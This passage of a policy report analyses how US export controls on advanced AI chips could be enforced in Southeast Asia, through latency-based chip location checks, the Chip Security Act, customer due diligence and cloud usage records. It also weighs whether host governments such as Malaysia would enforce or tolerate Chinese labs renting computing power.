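| Reply time | Maximum distance from Singapore | Could the chip be in Johor? | Could it be in Guangzhou? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | yes | no |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | yes | no |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | yes | only just |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | yes | yes |

A chip in Johor could take 40 milliseconds to respond because the network was busy. The test can therefore show that a chip is outside China but cannot prove that it is inside. Repeated slow responses would be a reason to send an inspector.

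Using several landmarks can narrow the area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that each reply time gives an estimate of distance, and that these estimates can be combined to find an approximate position. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as "relatively low precision". The area within 300 kilometres of Singapore includes Johor, Batam and part of Sumatra, so a 3-millisecond reply could not confirm that a chip was in the building named on a licence.

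This precision is enough to tell Johor from China because they are far apart. It would be less useful in northern Vietnam, because Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border. To rule China out, a landmark in Hanoi would have to receive a reply within 1.3 milliseconds, which an ordinary network might not manage.

The calculation also assumes that the key is still secret and that nobody has tampered with the landmark or the measurement. Avellar and Grunewald accept that capable adversaries could interfere with the test, and recommend a central register of chips and a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries. They also point out that a chip cannot respond until someone has installed and connected it. The 30 servers that Malaysian customs officers found in an airport warehouse would therefore not have responded to the test.

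### Trials and Nvidia's own software

Developers have built a rudimentary version for H100s. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites this demonstration as a reason to require the technology. The demonstration shows that an existing chip can take part in such a test, but not how often the test would raise false alarms across thousands of data centres.

Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The software will reportedly be offered first for Blackwell chips, and customers can choose whether to use it. An honest operator in Johor could use it to reassure suppliers and lenders. But as long as many honest operators have not installed it, a chip's failure to report its location is not suspicious. It would be suspicious if every chip were required to report.

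Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Nvidia takes in $12.5 million about every 17 minutes at its latest reported rate of sales.

The industry has been less positive in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the tracking bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Nvidia's own development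 work makes the account believable, though the company could think tracking feasible and still doubt that it would work reliably everywhere.

### The Chip Security Act

Foster supports the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad.

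The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepted periodic audits on site, and certifications by American companies that keep secure control of their chips, as alternatives to a timed reply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March 2026 text still calls for "periodic" audits and does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because a company that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

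Another dispute is about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that adding location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that run on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for the bill, says the text may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That answers the fear that Washington could switch off a data centre in Johor, but not the concern that badly written code could let attackers in. Avellar and Grunewald would limit that risk by isolating the location software as much as possible from the rest of the chip.

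Congress has been considering the measure as part of the annual defence bill. A June 2026 House amendment began with a government assessment of possible mechanisms, including ways to detect whether someone had illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip (US House of Representatives, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

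The defence bill published on 8 December would require businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House had not yet voted on the bill when the text came out. If the final law keeps the one-year limit, compulsory tracking may not start until late 2027, and chips already installed in Johor might not be covered unless someone moved or transferred them.

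A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. Chip tracking would do little to enforce that requirement, because a Blackwell chip in Johor would pass every location test even if a lab in Shanghai were renting it.

### Why asking who owns the customer is not enough

For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose a fuller know-your-customer check. The seller would collect the customer's registration number, owners, directors, data-centre addresses and intended use. It would then trace the owners up to the ultimate parent, compare the names with government blacklists and certify the result to BIS. Specialised software can find hidden links by searching company registers in many countries, but only if the registers are accurate and up to date.

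The headquarters test makes a company's ultimate parent legally important. Malaysian company filings cited by Tan name Megaspeed in Singapore as Speedmatrix's parent. A seller who checked only those filings would have found no company based in China and missed the links to Alibaba. The seller would also have needed to ask who was paying for the machines and who would use them.

Shell companies make it harder to establish ownership because they can put several legal owners between the buyer and the person in charge. A register may name a nominee or another company, and in some countries the public cannot see who is behind it. A company's managers may also make decisions somewhere other than its registered office. Cotton's letter describes near-empty Megaspeed offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and executives based mostly in China. Someone could have noticed this by visiting the offices, but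 not by checking the company register alone.

Resellers cause a different problem because their ownership may be genuine. A Singapore reseller with Singaporean shareholders can pass every check before it knows who its customers will be. Similarly, a cloud operator may find a new tenant a year after buying its servers. Avellar and Grunewald consider customer identification useful before a sale but unsuitable for continuous monitoring. Independent auditors could test whether sellers had asked the right questions, but they would still depend on someone reporting the later customers.

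### What usage records can show

Avellar and Grunewald rate site inspections and timed replies as highly effective, customer identification as moderately effective, and comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as weak. The November 2026 rule, published after their paper, depends heavily on who uses the chips and for what. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from early 2026, had described limits on remote access as a move from blocking shipments to managing computing power over time, and predicted that these limits would require more customer checks.

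A cloud operator has the most relevant records, because it must know which account has which machines and how much to charge. An auditor could use them to calculate how much computing each customer had done:

total operations = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

Suppose one customer rents 300 Blackwells for 30 days and another rents 3,000 for three days. Each completes about 7.8 × 10²³ operations, assuming a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation. Under the November 2026 rule, however, the first has 12 million TPP, exactly at the threshold, while the second has 120 million. The rule limits capacity, so an auditor must find out how many chips each customer could use at once as well as the monthly total.

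The bill goes to the account holder, which may be a reseller with customers of its own. A lab that rents from several operators will also look like a small customer to each of them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. That would require competitors to exchange information about their customers, some of it across borders.

Billing records are least useful for checking the exemption for commercial recommender systems. They can show that ByteDance used 5,000 chips for a month, but not whether the chips were ranking videos or training a language model. Comparing the declared use with the company's line of business would not help, since ByteDance does both. An auditor would need to look more closely at the workload, and cloud customers have good commercial reasons to object to that.

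## Policy analysis: can export controls be enforced through states that hedge?

Auditors face a general problem in compute governance when they cannot tell whether ByteDance's chips are ranking videos or training a language model. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring access to computing power. Sastry and colleagues (2024) made the standard case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people because large amounts of it are detectable, whoever holds it can exclude others, officials can quantify it, and very few companies make the chips.

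### What renting does to the four properties

Large AI clusters are easy to find because they fill huge buildings and draw tens of megawatts. This is also true in Johor, where the grid company has to connect them. But Sastry and colleagues accept that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. For that, the owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy concerns.

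Whoever holds a chip can rent out its use and still cut a user off at any time, if necessary by disconnecting the machine. In Johor the holder is usually a cloud operator. American officials can stop that operator from getting more chips, but they cannot cut off its customers themselves.

Counting chips is no harder in Malaysia than in Ohio, but measuring how much computing power Chinese companies rent is much harder. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most they could have rented, not evidence that they rented that much. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026) cites an estimate of about a million H100-equivalents, three quarters of them in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think-tank quoted by Garcia Herrero, estimates that computing power rented abroad makes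 up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027.

Renting hardly changes how concentrated the supply of advanced AI chips is. TSMC makes most of the world's supply, wherever the chips end up, and the November 2026 rule relies on this by requiring a licence to deliver them.

### The argument that hedging defeats the controls

The argument has four premises:

1. The host government can see what happens in its data centres.
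2. It gains more from tolerating evasion than from enforcing the controls.
3. If the United States cut off its chips, it could turn to Chinese ones.
4. Washington cannot punish it without harming itself.

A government in that position would know enough to enforce the controls but would have no reason to. It would ignore violations, and the controls would fail on its territory.

The conclusion also needs the unstated assumption that enforcement depends on the host. This is true of chips already in Johor, because American inspectors need Malaysian consent to visit them, but much less true of future deliveries. Nvidia's sellers have reportedly refused to supply cloud companies that serve any Chinese customers, and they needed no help from Malaysia.

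### What the host government can see

Gerald Mako, of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, argues in Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* that many Southeast Asian governments are constrained by "institutional capacity" rather than "political will". He writes that several of the region's regulators lack the expertise and resources to trace Chinese companies' layered ownership and monitor how tenants use the chips.

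If Mako is right, the controls may still fail, but through ignorance rather than hedging, and training and money would help more than threats. The explanation has limits, though, because Malaysia had not even required data centres to list their tenants, and asking for that list takes none of the skill needed to trace a chain of shell companies. Mako also mentions a Bangkok company that is connected to Thailand's national AI programme and that American authorities accused in May 2026 of helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers. The Thai government should find it easier to learn about such a company than about an obscure reseller.

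### What tolerance is worth

Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants. The figure would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. For Malaysia and Thailand she puts the share above 45%, so those two have the most to lose.

But much of the loss would fall on others. Bridge and DayOne, which have close ties to China, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and American private equity firms own four of the ten. Southeast Asian banks are more of a worry for the region's governments, because they provided 31% of the $48 billion in syndicated loans that data centres have raised since 2023.

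The gains from hosting may also be smaller than one would expect from the investment figures. Ramkishen Rajan, a professor at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, told Fortune (2026) that data centres bring lasting benefits only when they develop local suppliers and skills and give domestic companies access to computing power. A Chinese lab that rents a cluster in Johor and takes the finished model home pays for rent and electricity but does little of this.

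Since November 2026, Malaysia may lose the chips that all its other AI tenants need if it tolerates large Chinese rentals. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that the government advised operators to drop seven blacklisted companies, which suggests that ministers see the same risk. But giving up ByteDance would be much harder than giving up companies that were already in disgrace.

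### Chinese chips as a fallback

This is the weakest part of the argument at present. By Garcia Herrero's figures, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a rival chip from China's Cambricon perform 55% to 75% below an H100, so an operator would need two to four of them to replace one H100. Replacing a Blackwell, which has about 2.5 times the total processing performance of an H100, would take roughly six to ten.

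Chinese AI chips are also in short supply. SMIC, the manufacturer that Chinese AI chip designers depend on, has limited capacity, and phone and car chipmakers compete for it. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Noah Tan's 2026 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a severe near-term shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. The November 2026 rule may make it worse. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* expect the new restrictions to disrupt China's own supply in the short term, depending on how strictly officials enforce them. Beijing would have to send processors to Malaysia while its own labs were short of them. The plan that a Malaysian deputy minister announced and then disowned in 2025 involved only 3,000 Ascend chips.

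Even with plenty of Huawei's Ascend chips, Johor would struggle to fill its data centres. Chinese labs rent there largely because they cannot get the best Nvidia chips at home, and they have little reason to go abroad for Huawei's.

Switching to guard against American pressure would also expose a government to Chinese pressure. Huawei has cloud data centres in Thailand, Singapore, the Philippines and Indonesia, and The Diplomat (2025) reports that staff in China configure and update the centres' systems. The host countries cannot audit those systems without Huawei's permission.

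Southeast Asia has a fallback as a user of AI. Associated Press of Pakistan's *China's 'token factories' offer Southeast Asia faster path to AI adoption* describes a company in Nanning, in southern China, that keeps the machines there, runs the models and sells the output to Southeast Asia over a dedicated line. It has signed agreements with Indonesian and Malaysian partners. The economist Danny Quah told Fortune that in AI the region's countries are "consumers, not competitors". Buying AI output this way may be good enough for a consumer, but it does not help a landlord with an empty data centre in Johor.

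### What punishment would cost Washington

The United States can punish host countries. It has already done so to four in Southeast Asia by requiring licences for their chips, and it limited the damage to itself by exempting American companies. Harsher measures would hurt the United States more. Noah Tan counts more than $21 billion of investment by American hyperscalers in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. He also warns that countries that turn away from American chips might abandon American technical standards and data rules.

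Beijing is a more serious obstacle to enforcement than any host government. In 2025 the United States extended its controls to companies majority-owned by listed Chinese firms. China responded to this and to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. It makes 93% of these magnets, including those that American arms manufacturers need. The two governments then suspended the extended controls and the rare earth restrictions for a year. Garcia Herrero expects the future of the chip rule to depend on talks before the truce ends on 10 January 2027. If Washington relaxes the rule in those talks, it will be because of Chinese leverage, and Malaysian hedging will have played little part.

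### Strict licensing and penalties

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued for strict controls in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Noah Tan argues that it makes little sense to forbid a sale but let the buyer rent the same computing power. Tan adds that closing the rental route would make Chinese companies value licences for physical chips more, which would give American negotiators more to trade.

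He also gives the main objection, that Washington can use this leverage only once. Cutting off rentals while they pose little danger would speed up China's move to its own chips and leave Washington without this option in a real emergency. The November rule partly addresses this, because BIS reviews applications case by case and can grant more or fewer licences as circumstances change. But BIS cannot make a Chinese lab return to Nvidia once the lab has rewritten its software for Huawei.

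Charles Wessner argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, which needs sustained investment at home. A supporter of strict controls could agree and still want the delay. Whether the delay justifies the drawbacks of controls depends on its purpose, and IST points out that Washington has not decided what its controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure success.

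Another weakness of penalties on host countries is that many of the alleged organisers live elsewhere. *5G CATS* describes the arrest in October 2026 of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business in California. An indictment alleges that the business sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. An import restriction on Malaysian goods would not have deterred a seller in California.

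### Access for trusted operators

A less drastic policy would let operators choose their customers within limits, provided they accept checks. Noah Tan suggests strict customer checks for companies connected to the Entity List, audits when a customer's use passes a threshold, and licence reviews only for clusters large enough to train a frontier model. Avellar and Grunewald cite an assurance framework from G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, that is meant to secure American AI infrastructure across the Pax Silica countries. Singapore belongs to that group, and its ministers asked for "trusted access" in November.

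Relying on trusted operators is attractive because they have something to lose and because only the operator can exclude a tenant immediately. The present exemption is a crude version of this approach, since it depends on a company having its headquarters in the United States and not on how it checks its customers.

Noah Tan's threshold would be much higher than the rule's. If a chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, completing a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 12,900 chips, 43 times the 300 Blackwells that now trigger a licence. BIS would have far fewer operators to watch but would miss a great deal. Tan plays down the Jakarta deal, arguing that its 2,300 chips were orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. By the same calculation, the 90-day run would need about six times as many chips, and the 2,300 could have finished it in about 17 months. The gap would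 be wider for a larger model.

Noah Tan acknowledges that a lab can evade detection by spreading its work over several clusters, using shell companies and disguising where it connects from. Pooling warning signs would expose such a lab only if all the operators it rented from took part.

### Leaving lawful leasing open

Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that export controls encourage Chinese alternatives, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). When Chinese companies rent chips instead of owning them, the chips also stay where a future American government could act against the supplier.

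The evidence for lock-in is poor. IST found that allowing H200 sales did not appear to change China's push for its own chips, and China Money Network reports that Beijing has been hesitant to buy them. China was also pursuing chip independence before the 2022 controls, as some commentators cited by Sastry and colleagues point out. The controls may have accelerated that effort, but leasing is unlikely to end it.

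Bresnick (2026) raises a different objection in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, arguing that the infrastructure securing America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. American influence over the hardware would then help Chinese companies win customers for their models.

A better argument for leasing is that it could help the United States gather intelligence. American surveillance law lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, so it might learn what Chinese labs are doing. This is a reason to prefer that the labs rent from Oracle, but not a reason to permit rentals from Indosat or Aolani, which are not American. Noah Tan thinks Chinese companies probably choose data centres in third countries because American agencies can see less there.

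In the Hudson Institute memo *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, John Lee (2026) warns that the United States will lose its influence over the region's AI standards unless it does better than China at building local partnerships. This argument supports serving Malaysian banks and Indonesian hospitals, but not renting clusters to the Chinese AI company Moonshot.

### Whose law applies?

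Singapore and Malaysia hold that one country's export controls do not bind other countries. This position is sound under their own law. Noah Tan expects host countries to resent rules that cost them revenue and extend American authority over buildings on their soil.

Washington replies that nobody has to buy American chips and that a seller may attach conditions. This argument is sound for a company that accepts a licence, but weaker for an operator that bought its chips in 2025 without such conditions. It also does not justify threatening a country's other exports over its officials' failure to police an American rule.

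The dispute matters less in practice than it seems. Malaysia denies any duty to enforce foreign controls, but it told data centres to comply with the November rule two days after Washington announced it, CNA reported. Mako advises the region's governments to build their own capacity to check ownership and use, and to coordinate their controls so that outside powers cannot play them off against each other. They could then enforce rules they had chosen, but agreeing on those rules would be difficult because Malaysia and Thailand have many more Chinese tenants than their neighbours.

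### Where the computing would go

A Chinese company cannot escape the data-centre control by moving a large rental from Johor to Osaka. Noah Tan mentions a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips, over 40 times the threshold, through a Japanese provider. Garcia Herrero says deals in Japan are already under review. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot wanted capacity mainly for running models, though it also asked about training clusters. Chinese companies can rent below the threshold anywhere, so they may split their work into smaller pieces rather than move it whole.

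The licence requirement for chip shipments covers only five countries, so a cloud company with no Chinese customers could avoid it for now by building elsewhere.

The chip rule favours American hyperscalers in Johor, where they could take over halls that Chinese tenants leave. They would mostly lease, since cloud companies built only 16% of the region's data centres for themselves, compared with 48% of capacity in the United States. But Donald Trump announced in November that he would restrict American companies from building data centres abroad, which would keep some of them out of Johor. The details of his plan are still unsettled. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) reports an estimate by Kenanga Research that about 36% of American hyperscalers' overseas capacity could move home, which would affect about 10% of Malaysia's pipeline. Those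 figures imply that hyperscalers account for about 28% of the pipeline.

Chinese companies might also rent chips inside the United States. Noah Tan warned in May that closing only the foreign route would encourage this, because BIS has few powers over chips that never leave the country. The November rule works through exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so the domestic route still appears open unless Congress closes it.

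The rest of the work would have to move to hardware in China. Huxiu describes new clusters of Ascend processors in inland hubs such as Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, where 800 megawatts are planned and the first 120 took a year to deliver. DeepSeek ran the later stages of training for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascends. But Southeast Asia has the equivalent of 750,000 H100s by Huxiu's estimate, and replacing them would take between 1.7 and 3 million chips, based on Garcia Herrero's performance figures. China is unlikely to have that many to spare soon. In the short term, some training will probably be late or not happen, which is what the rule's supporters want.

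### Schemes to monitor computing power worldwide

Some researchers treat the American controls as a trial run for international agreements on AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building verification into chips, calls the American definitions of AI chips a "useful real world proof of concept". It says the October 2023 update covered the right chips so well that smuggling replaced legal circumvention. The definitions did work, but the large rentals of 2025 and 2026 show that legal circumvention also continued. An agreement that defined the chips correctly but did not cover their remote users could be circumvented in the same way.

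*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) values export controls because they operate at the border and can prevent a dangerous accumulation of computing power. It proposes an international council to set the rules, while each country keeps its enforcement powers. In Johor, however, Chinese labs accumulated computing power without bringing a chip into China, and a council would still depend on national regulators who may not know who the data centres' tenants are.

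*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that hardware controls become necessary where export controls rest on assumptions that nobody can verify. The case is good for diverted chips, which could transmit their approximate location. It is weaker for rented chips, because a processor cannot detect who pays for the account. Requiring operators to disclose their customers would fill more of that gap at less cost.

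None of these works studies how hedging governments would behave under a treaty. Malaysia's record is an uncertain guide, because Malaysia has been responding to controls that the United States wrote for its own advantage. A government might more willingly enforce an agreement that it had helped write and that applied the same limits to American companies.
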